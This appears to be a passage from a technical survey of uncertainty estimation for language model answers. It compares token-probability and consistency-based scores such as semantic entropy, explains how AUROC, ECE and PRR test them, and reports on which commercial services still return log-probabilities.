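# Consistency-based and information-theoretic uncertainty estimates for language model outputs: cost, calibration and adaptability

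## What is an uncertainty estimate, and how is it tested?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. An uncertainty estimate is an attempt to tell them apart without knowing the correct answer. It gives each answer a number, the uncertainty score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A hospital could then send high-scoring answers to a doctor for checking instead of showing them to a patient.

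Most uncertainty scores use one of two kinds of evidence. Information-theoretic scores use the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. Consistency-based scores measure how closely several answers to the same question agree in meaning. A newer family called CoCoA (Confidence and Consistency-based Approaches) multiplies the two kinds of score.

### How a model produces an answer

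Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end.

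The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one (here, "all"). The same model and prompt then always give the same answer, called the greedy answer. This may not be the most probable answer. For example, the first token might be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. If A's most probable continuation has probability 0.5 and B's has probability 1, greedy decoding picks A and produces an answer with probability 0.30, although the answer starting with B has probability 0.40.

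The alternative is sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" comes up about 44 times in 100. Two runs may therefore give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

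Temperature matters a good deal for consistency-based measures because they compare sampled answers with each other. In *Position*, a paper critical of the whole field, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) point out that the samples are all alike near temperature zero. There is then no disagreement to measure, and the scores are often no better than guessing.

### What the score describes

*CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) defines an uncertainty function as a mapping U(y | x) that assigns a level of uncertainty to an output y, given an input x. Its simplest example is 1 − p(y | x), where p is the sequence probability, the product of the answer's token probabilities. If a model answers "Charles Darwin" with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, the product is 0.855 and the uncertainty score is 0.145.

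Some consistency-based measures score the question rather than a particular answer. One counts the distinct meanings among the sampled answers. If ten samples contain three meanings, the score is 3 whichever answer the user sees, even one that no other sample agrees with.

### Missing knowledge and several good answers

A model's answers can vary even when none of them is wrong. When asked for an animal that lives in the desert, an example from *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model may spread its probability over camels, scorpions and foxes, all of which are correct. A model that never learned the date of an obscure battle may also spread its probability over a dozen different years. A score that measures only the spread will be high in both cases, though the model is likely to be wrong only about the battle.

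Statisticians have older names for a similar distinction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can reduce it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in what is being predicted. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training data would let a model improve on a 50% estimate for heads. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) applies the terms to language, where a model may have learned the answer and still give several valid responses because the question is ambiguous or several phrasings are equally good.

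Papers use these terms differently, though. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) describes disagreement among a model's samples as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) classes the spread of a single fixed model's predictions as aleatoric, and defines epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of the model's true parameters. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) rejects the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as too crude for language models.

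It seems more useful to classify uncertainty by what a system should do next, as *Why Don't You Know?* does. If the system lacks knowledge, it should decline to answer or look the answer up. If several answers are good, it can give any of them with confidence. The paper adds ambiguous questions as a third case, where the system should ask the user what they meant. A single number can't distinguish these three cases.

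### Which scores need token probabilities

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can read its token probabilities, but customers of a commercial service may get only text. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) classifies some thirty methods as "white-box" if they need the model's internal numbers and "black-box" if they need only text. The main methods compare as follows.

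| Score | What it measures | What it needs | Answers generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Product of the answer's token probabilities | Token probabilities | One |
| Perplexity | Exponential of the average negative log-probability per token | Token probabilities | One |
| Mean token entropy | Average spread of the next-token distribution | The full distribution at each position | One |
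| Semantic entropy | Spread of probability over groups of answers that share a meaning | Token probabilities (a variant uses text only) | Several |
| Number of semantic sets | Count of distinct meanings | Text only | Several |
| CoCoA | An information-theoretic measure times average dissimilarity to other samples | Token probabilities and text | Several |
| Verbalized confidence | The model's own statement of how sure it is | Text only | Usually one |

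Access to token probabilities has become inconsistent. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* says that parameter support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that was active in March 2026, a user quotes an error message showing that a request for token probabilities was rejected for reasoning models. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user reported in January 2026 that both models returned token probabilities with reasoning switched off, but returned an empty list when the user also asked for output in a fixed format. Anthropic's documentation for using Claude through OpenAI's software kit says that its service ignores the field requesting token probabilities. Users of such services may be limited to consistency-based measures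 and verbalized confidence.

### Ranking and calibration

Uncertainty scores should have two different properties. The first is good ranking, also called discrimination, which means that wrong answers get higher uncertainty than right ones. The second is calibration, which concerns confidence, or uncertainty reversed and placed on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scores are calibrated, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct.

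The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Zero is perfect. Hobelsberger and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, a common choice.

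For ranking, the most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot of true positives against false positives, but the number has a simpler meaning:

AUROC = probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one

Ties count as half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance.

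A method can do well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse. Suppose five of ten answers are correct, and a method gives each correct answer a confidence of 0.6 and each wrong one 0.5. Every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. But the answers at 0.6 are all correct, a gap of 0.4 between confidence and accuracy, and the answers at 0.5 are all wrong, a gap of 0.5. Each group is half of the total, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is very poor. A second method that gives all ten answers 0.5 has a perfect ECE of 0, because half of them are correct. But every comparison between a correct and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5 and the scores are useless for finding the errors.

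Poor calibration is the less serious failure because it can be corrected. With some labelled examples, an engineer can learn that the first method gives 0.6 to right answers and 0.5 to wrong ones, and replace those scores with 1 and 0. This brings ECE to zero and leaves the ranking unchanged. Replacing scores can't fix the other method, because its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. ECE also depends on the bins. If one bin held all ten of the first method's answers, their average confidence would be 0.55 and their accuracy 0.5, so ECE would be only 0.05.

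Many raw scores, such as a negative log-probability, have no upper limit and must be mapped onto the 0-to-1 scale before they can be used in the ECE formula. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues treat raw scores as good for ranking but potentially confusing to users, and they fit the mapping on separate data.

### Selective prediction

The most direct use of a score is selective prediction, in which the system answers only when uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise abstains or refers the question to a person. In the example above, answering only at 0.6 or more would cover half the questions and get all of them right.

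Good ranking is enough for deciding when to answer if the operator can tune the threshold on labelled examples. Calibration matters when someone reads the estimate as a probability. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer only when the chance of being right exceeds 80%. If its estimates are badly calibrated, a threshold of 0.8 will make it answer too often or too rarely.

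The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, tests selective prediction over a whole range of thresholds. The evaluator discards the most uncertain answers step by step and plots the average quality of those that remain. Discarding at random leaves average quality flat. An oracle that already knew the quality of every answer would discard the worst first, and the curve would climb as steeply as possible. PRR places the score between the two:

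PRR = (area under the score's curve − area under the random curve) / (area under the oracle's curve − area under the random curve)

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches random rejection, and a negative value means rejecting answers by the score removes good ones faster than chance would. Unlike AUROC, PRR doesn't require each answer to be marked right or wrong, so it suits translations and summaries.

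PRR figures from different papers are often not comparable, because evaluators stop discarding answers at different points. In the CoCoA paper, Vashurin and colleagues stop at 50% so that extreme rejection can't inflate the results, while *Why Don't You Know?* goes up to 75%. The latter paper used PRR to measure how much worse uncertainty estimates perform on questions with several good answers. The researchers built 539 matched sets of questions, each with one version that had a single correct answer and another that accepted any of several. Averaged over five models, the PRR of sequence probability fell from 0.580 on the single-answer questions to 0.417 on the others. Semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429, and verbalized confidence from 0.611 to 0.262.

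Averages like these can hide rare but dangerous mistakes. Chen and colleagues argue that a method with an AUROC of 0.80 may still give high confidence to a particular false medical or legal claim. They would rather fix the false alarm rate on correct answers at a very low level, such as below 0.1%, and count how many wrong answers the method still catches.

### Who decides what is correct

All of these tests require a person or a program to judge the quality of the answers. Nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be, so researchers use correctness instead. Correctness is easy to judge in a multiple-choice test, but a free-text answer can be correct in many wordings. Researchers therefore have to choose a judge that will accept both "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

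Many papers have judged correctness by word overlap with a reference answer, measured by a formula such as ROUGE-L. Overlap is a matter of degree, so AUROC also needs a threshold above which an answer counts as correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists the thresholds used in earlier papers. Several used 0.5 for ROUGE-L, while others tried values from 0.1 to 1.0. Vashurin and colleagues call the choice "quite arbitrary" in their benchmark paper. They also note that an answer that differs from the reference only by a "not" will score well on overlap despite stating the opposite.

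Random mistakes by the judge do limited harm. They move every method's AUROC towards 0.5 but, with enough data, don't change how the methods rank. According to Ielanskyi and colleagues, if the judge flips each label with probability p, an AUROC of A becomes A × (1 − 2p) + p. With one label in ten wrong, a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.78 on a test set split evenly between right and wrong answers.

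A test of an uncertainty score can mislead when the judge and the score err for the same reason. The best-documented reason is length. Sequence probability shrinks with every extra token, so long answers look uncertain. One common version of ROUGE-L also marks long answers down, even when they are right. Sequence probability then appears to detect errors when it is partly detecting length. Santilli and colleagues tested eight methods on four datasets and four models, and found that changing only the judge changed the ranking of the methods. Counting the tokens in an answer was competitive under several of the overlap and similarity judges, but came last when another language model was the judge. Language-model judges also agreed best with human annotators on 450 sampled answers, though the researchers warn against using the same model both as judge and as part of the method under test.

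This can make a method look better than it is, deliberately or not. Ielanskyi and colleagues checked how often each method finished in the top three across datasets, then repeated the count using the judge that most favored each method. Perplexity rose from 12.5% of cases to 44%, and answer length, which is hardly an uncertainty estimate, rose from 31% to 56%. They recommend averaging results over several language-model judges with different prompts, and using tasks such as programming where software can check the answer exactly. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance could reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. A lead of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC under one judge is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

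## What do token probabilities say about a single answer?

Most answers contain several tokens, so a score for the whole answer has to combine their probabilities. Suppose a model writes a three-token answer and gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8.

### Sequence probability, perplexity and entropy

Sequence probability multiplies the three numbers. For a prompt x and an answer y with L tokens, the formula is:

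p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

In the example, this gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, and an uncertainty score of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Programs usually store the negative logarithm of the product instead, here −ln 0.36 = 1.02, because the product for a long answer can be too small for a computer to represent. The negative logarithm ranks answers in the same order as the uncertainty score.

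In the CoCoA paper, Vashurin and colleagues show that 1 − p, here 0.64, is the expected score if a second answer sampled from the model gets 1 when it differs from the first in any way and 0 when it is identical. So 64% of new samples would differ from this answer, but the difference could be anything from a comma to a contradiction.

Perplexity averages over the tokens before removing the logarithm:

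perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × ln p(y | x))

The example gives exp(1.02 / 3) = 1.41. On average, the model was about as unsure at each step as if it were choosing among 1.41 equally likely tokens. A model that was certain of every token would score 1.

Both formulas ignore the tokens that the model didn't choose. Mean token entropy includes them. At each position it takes the entropy of the whole next-token distribution, then averages over the answer:

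mean token entropy = (1/L) × sum over positions of H, where H = −sum over the vocabulary of p × ln p

Suppose that each of the three tokens had a single alternative, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The mean token entropy is then 0.51. If the middle token instead had five alternatives at 0.1 each, the mean would rise to 0.77, while sequence probability and perplexity would stay the same. However, entropy doesn't depend on which token the program picked, so it is still low at a position where sampling draws a token with a probability of 0.01 but the model gave another token a very high probability.

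### Length and the decisive token

Sequence probability falls as answers get longer. An answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a sequence probability of 0.36, the same as the three-token example. With 100 tokens at the same probability, it falls to 0.006. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging log-probabilities over tokens, so it is 1.05 for both answers.

Averaging over tokens can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a 20-token sentence about a treaty has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and a year with a probability of 0.2. The model is largely guessing the year, yet the sentence's perplexity is only 1.09, slightly better than the 1.11 of a sentence with 0.9 at every position. The sentence with the guessed year also has the higher sequence probability, 0.17 against 0.12.

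The treaty sentence is much more certain than the three-token example by perplexity (1.09 against 1.41) but less certain by sequence probability (0.17 against 0.36).

Neither score works well for long answers. For the LM-Polygraph benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues grouped the outputs of two models on seven datasets by length. The PRR of sequence probability was 0.71 for answers of one or two characters and 0.26 for those longer than 210. Perplexity had the same two values, and mean token entropy fell from 0.68 to 0.17. The groups differ in task as well as length, since the shortest answers are mostly multiple-choice letters and the longer ones include summaries and worked solutions. Both models were base models, and later training can change their probabilities.

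One remedy is to score each factual claim separately, multiplying only the probabilities of the tokens that express it. Vashurin and colleagues tested this on model-written biographies, using GPT-4 to split the text into claims and check them. For English text from Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 0.65 for sequence probability and 0.62 for perplexity, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

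### The wording problem

The main objection to all these scores is that a model spreads its probability over wordings as well as meanings. Asked where the Eiffel Tower is, it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It is in Paris" 0.3 and "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" 0.1. These answers all mean the same thing, and that meaning has a total probability of at least 0.9. Yet the uncertainty score is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.9 for the last.

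The proper remedy would be to add up the probabilities of every wording with the same meaning, but Vashurin and colleagues note in the CoCoA paper that this is impossible with only one answer. One answer also gives little information about the rest of the distribution. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, the remaining 0.5 could belong to longer ways of saying Paris or to Lyon.

The problem is smaller when the format leaves little choice of wording. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, sequence probability was the best method in the LM-Polygraph benchmark for one model and second best for the other. On summaries, which can be worded in many ways, most scores of this kind ranked outputs about as well as chance or worse.

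Claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, deals with part of the problem without generating more answers. It replaces each token with the model's own alternatives, and a second model classifies each new claim as agreeing with the original, contradicting it or doing neither. CCP then divides the probability of the agreeing alternatives by the combined probability of those that agree or contradict. Suppose a model writes "Darwin was born in 1809", and its probabilities for the last position are 0.3 for "1809", 0.4 for "Shrewsbury", 0.2 for "England" and 0.1 for "1812". The places neither agree with the year nor contradict it, so CCP drops them and returns 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. In the biography test, CCP raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74 for Mistral 7B, but only from 0.65 to 0.68 for Jais 13B's English text.

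### Entropy over whole answers

Another approach is to estimate how widely the model spreads its probability over complete answers. Nobody can list every possible answer, so Monte Carlo sequence entropy draws K answers at random and averages their negative log-probabilities:

sequence entropy ≈ −(1/K) × sum over samples of ln p(sample | x)

This describes the question rather than one answer, and no longer depends on how a single answer was worded. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, it did worse than sequence probability on answers of one or two characters (a PRR of 0.62 against 0.71) but better on answers of 139 to 210 characters (0.60 against 0.38).

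Sequence entropy counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers. A model that splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "It is in Paris" has the same sequence entropy as one that splits it evenly between "Paris" and "Lyon". Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the samples by meaning before computing the entropy.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, argue that a good estimate doesn't need meanings at all. Their method, PRO (short for "probability only"), generates ten responses and keeps the K most probable, with probabilities p₁ down to p_K:

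PRO = −ln p_K − sum over the K responses of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / p_K)

The formula gives a lower bound on the true entropy if the search has found the most probable responses, because every other response then has a probability of at most p_K. PRO treats all the remaining probability as if it belonged to responses with probability p_K, which gives the smallest entropy it could contribute. With K = 1, the score is the negative log-probability of the top response. If the top response has a probability of 0.36 and the next has 0.24, the score is 1.02 with K = 1 and 1.28 with K = 2.

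PRO sets K by removing responses whose probability is below a threshold, α. The researchers tuned α on about 100 labelled examples for each combination of model and dataset. They tested five open models, from Gemma-2B to Falcon-40B, on three sets of factual questions. PRO had an average AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the top response's negative log-probability alone. It had the best or joint-best score in 11 of the 15 combinations.

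About two thirds of PRO's average gain comes from two results with Llama2-13B, where AUROC rose from 0.684 to 0.802 on TriviaQA and from 0.600 to 0.716 on SciQ. In five other combinations of model and dataset, the tuned threshold was above 0.5. Two different answers can't both have a probability above 0.5, so PRO could keep only one, and its AUROC was within 0.002 of the simpler score's. The researchers also marked answers correct by their word overlap with a reference, a method that can favor scores that depend on length.

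PRO's lead over plain entropy looks much larger, at 0.739 against 0.600, but this entropy baseline differs from the Monte Carlo estimate above. Nguyen and colleagues compute it by summing −p × ln p over only the responses they generated, which leaves out the probability of all other responses. Ten responses with a probability of 0.001 each would add up to only 0.07, suggesting near certainty even though the model has spread its probability very thinly. PRO would give 6.9. The result shows that PRO handles missing answers better than this baseline does, but not that ignoring meaning is harmless.

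### Entropy along one answer

A single average also hides how uncertainty varies within an answer. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) uses that variation to estimate a model's accuracy on a whole category of questions, so an operator can see where the model does badly without marking every answer.

The system computes entropy at each token position from the 20 most probable tokens. It summarizes these entropies with statistics such as the mean, maximum, spread and several percentiles. A small classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, turns these statistics into a probability that the answer is correct. Averaging the probabilities over a category gives the estimated accuracy for that category.

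The researchers tested nine models on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. They trained the classifier on one easy benchmark and one hard one, then estimated accuracy on the other eight. The average error ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-Mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. The choice of training data mattered more than the classifier's design. Depending on the model, the median error was 20 to 27 points with one training benchmark and 6 to 16 with four.

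A much simpler method, which applies a threshold to one statistic and counts the answers that pass, did at least as well as the classifier. With maximum entropy as the statistic, its median error over all the training sets was 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier. However, the classifier can also learn from graded scores, not just right-or-wrong labels.

No single statistic was reliable across models. On the MATH benchmark, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.41 for GPT-OSS 20B, which is worse than chance, while the total negative log-probability reached 0.91. The total may partly reflect response length. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, and a solution cut off before its final answer would have a high total and count as wrong.

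Good estimates for a category don't imply good estimates for each answer. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found almost no relation between the two, and some category estimates were accurate even when the classifier could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Errors on individual answers can cancel out in an average. The system is therefore much better suited to finding weak areas than to deciding whether to show a user a particular answer.

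The results were less consistent on open-ended conversations. The researchers had GPT-5.4-Mini grade responses in 11 categories of real user requests, then trained the system on ten categories and used it to predict the grades in the eleventh. The predictions correlated with the grades at 0.79 to 0.91 for four of the nine models. For the other five, correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Response length doesn't explain the best result, 0.91 for Phi-3.5-Mini, because length alone had a correlation of only 0.13. The researchers couldn't say why the method works for some models and not others. They advise retraining it whenever the operator changes settings such as temperature or answer format, because these can change entropy without changing quality.

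### Which commercial services provide token probabilities

The main commercial providers now restrict access to token probabilities. Where OpenAI supports the feature, developers receive the log-probability of each output token and of its top alternatives, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. Developers can use these values to calculate sequence probability and perplexity, and to approximate entropy.

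OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so log-probabilities are unavailable for them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that developers can still get log-probabilities from them by turning reasoning off.

Developers who use Claude through the OpenAI SDK always get an empty log-probability field, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. The interface also allows only one answer per request, so developers must send a separate request for each answer they want to compare.

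Google offered log-probabilities for Gemini but has withdrawn them from its 3.X models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced the feature on Google's Vertex AI service in July 2025. In a later thread on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that requests to two Gemini 3-series models had begun to fail that day. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked whether this was a bug and was told that the service was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. Users' reports conflict on the older Gemini 2.5 models. J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from 2.5 Flash, but someone in the other thread wrote that they had stopped working on 2.5 too.

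## What does agreement among repeated answers measure?

A model will usually state a fact it has learned each time a user asks, but if it hasn't learned the fact, random sampling tends to produce a different guess each time. Consistency-based measures therefore measure how far a model's answers concentrate on one meaning. Answers can agree and still be wrong, so researchers have to test how often agreement and correctness go together.

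*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) describes a procedure that most of these measures follow. The procedure is to sample several answers to the same prompt, compute a similarity for each pair, and summarize the similarities in a single score.

### Comparing meanings

The comparison that requires the least computation is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. It ignores word order, and adding "not" to an answer barely changes the score, as with the overlap formulas used to judge correctness.

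Most researchers prefer a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) use one with 1.5 billion parameters, much smaller than most of the models under test. They attach the question to each answer, because "Paris" alone isn't a statement and can't entail anything. They also check entailment in both directions. "Born in Shrewsbury" entails "born in England", but not the reverse, so the two don't mean the same thing.

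Lin and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers by the probability that one entails the other, averaged over both directions. They found that the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the formula used to summarize the similarities, and that entailment worked better than lack of contradiction. When a model was asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, its ten answers included "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Most of the answers were useless, but few contradicted each other, so the contradiction-based score suggested low uncertainty. The entailment-based score suggested high uncertainty.

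### A worked example

Suppose a model's greedy answer to "Where was Charles Darwin born?" is "Shrewsbury", and the program then draws five samples. The table gives invented similarities between them.

| | Shrewsbury | In Shrewsbury | Probably Shrewsbury | Somewhere in England | Edinburgh | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrewsbury | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 |
| In Shrewsbury | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 |
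| Probably Shrewsbury | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Somewhere in England | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Edinburgh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The simplest score compares the greedy answer with each of the M samples:

average dissimilarity = (1/M) × sum over samples of (1 − similarity to the answer)

The similarities to "Shrewsbury" are 1, 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the score is (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 1) / 5 = 0.40.

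Other scores also use the similarities between samples. They treat the samples as points in a graph, with a line between each pair weighted by similarity. A sample's degree is its row total, and the degree matrix is a table of these totals. Lin and colleagues use it to compute the average dissimilarity over all pairs:

average pairwise dissimilarity = 1 − (sum of degrees) / M²

In this example, that is 1 − 11.4/25 = 0.54. Dividing a single sample's degree by M gives that sample's confidence, which is 0.6 for "Shrewsbury" and 0.2 for "Edinburgh".

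A third approach sorts the samples into groups that share a meaning. The first three samples form one group and the other two stand alone, so the number of meanings is 3. This treats "Somewhere in England" as entirely different from "Shrewsbury", though the two are compatible. A score based on the graph Laplacian allows for partial overlap. The Laplacian is a matrix computed from the similarities W and the degree matrix D (I is the identity matrix):

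L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

Laplacian score = sum over the eigenvalues λ of L of max(0, 1 − λ)

If the samples fell into groups with similarity 1 within each group and 0 between groups, L would have one eigenvalue of 0 for each group and the rest would be 1, so the score would equal the number of groups. With the similarities in the table, the score is 2.65 instead of 3 because "Somewhere in England" counts as partly the same as the Shrewsbury answers. In real examples from Lin and colleagues, ten answers about which band Roger Waters belonged to scored slightly above 2, while ten answers about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier scored almost 6.

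Several other measures use the same graph. Eccentricity uses the Laplacian's eigenvectors to place the answers in space and measures their distance from the center. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which computes an entropy from the eigenvalues of a related matrix.

Semantic entropy uses the size of each group as well as the number of groups:

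semantic entropy = −sum over groups of p × ln p, where p is the group's share of the answers

The groups hold 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of the samples, which gives an entropy of 0.95 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Five samples with the same meaning would score 0, and five samples with five different meanings would score 1.61.

### Scoring the answer or the question

Only average dissimilarity depends on which answer the user sees. If the system showed "Edinburgh" instead of "Shrewsbury", the scores would compare as follows.

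| Score | User sees "Shrewsbury" | User sees "Edinburgh" |
|---|---|---|
| Average dissimilarity | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average pairwise dissimilarity | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Number of meanings | 3 | 3 |
| Laplacian score | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.95 | 0.95 |

This matters when the greedy answer disagrees with the samples. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model what currency Cyprus uses. Its greedy answer was the outdated "Cyprus pound", but all ten samples were forms of "euro". Semantic entropy would be zero if the samples were correctly grouped as one meaning. The average dissimilarity between the greedy answer and the samples was 0.976, a clear warning that this answer was unreliable.

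The difference also appears in average results. Fadeeva and colleagues tested six versions of three open models on six sets of questions with short answers. Averaged over the models, PRR was 0.42 for average dissimilarity, 0.35 for semantic entropy and 0.36 for sequence probability, which needs no extra samples. So repeated answers aren't always more informative than the probabilities of one answer, and it matters a lot whether they are compared with the answer the user will see.

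### Semantic entropy in practice

A program with access to token probabilities can weight the groups by probability instead of by sample count. It adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers in each group and divides each sum by the total for all groups. If the three groups in the Darwin example had probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05, their shares would be 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, and semantic entropy would fall from 0.95 to 0.57.

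In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Grouping the first two lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

The researchers tested the method on the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, sampling ten answers per question. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the samples had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model answered correctly and 3.89 when it answered incorrectly. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy gave 0.83. The gap was wider on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, with 0.66 for counting and 0.77 for semantic entropy.

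*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test on 30 combinations of task and model, all with models that are now old. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. The version that only counts samples did about as well as the one that uses probabilities, which is useful when a commercial service returns only text. The researchers designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It can't detect errors that a model repeats every time.

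For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into factual claims and have a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sample new answers to each question and compute the semantic entropy of those answers. Without this step, sampled biographies that mention family in one sample and career in the next would look uncertain even if the model answered consistently about every fact.

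Researchers compute semantic entropy in different ways. The formula above, which Farquhar and colleagues use, weights each group by its share. Kuhn and colleagues instead average −ln p over the groups, counting each group equally. The Darwin example then scores 1.24 instead of 0.95, so a threshold tuned for one formula won't suit the other.

Grouping also introduces errors. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some of the sampled answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The program put these in separate groups and wrongly reported high uncertainty. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), several automatic grouping methods agreed with a human's groupings on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs of answers.

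Some tasks don't need a similarity model. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang et al., 2026) extracts the final number or letter from each of five responses and computes entropy over exact matches. Across four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper concludes that grouping by meaning adds nothing on structured tasks, but its version of semantic entropy also groups by exact match, so comparing these two nearly identical methods can't show what a similarity model would add.

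Their best result, an AUROC of 0.963 on prompts such as "List 3 colors as a JSON array with exactly 3 items", needs similar caution. For these prompts, the extracted "answer" is whether the response followed the instruction. An operator who can check this can already identify the wrong responses and has little need for an uncertainty score.

Five samples also give a coarse scale. The answers can split in only seven ways, from complete agreement to five different answers, so semantic entropy based on counts can take only seven values. If one answer differs from the other four, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.50.

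### Testing the consistency hypothesis

All these measures assume that correct answers resemble the other samples more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into three statements that they could test:

- **Sim-Any:** a correct answer is more similar to the other answers, right or wrong, than an incorrect answer is.
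- **Sim-Correct:** a correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect answer is to the correct ones.
- **Sim-Separate:** correct answers are more similar to each other than incorrect answers are to each other.

Only Sim-Any leads directly to an uncertainty score, since the other two require knowing which answers are correct. For each statement, the researchers used a one-sided t-test to check whether the mean similarity was higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

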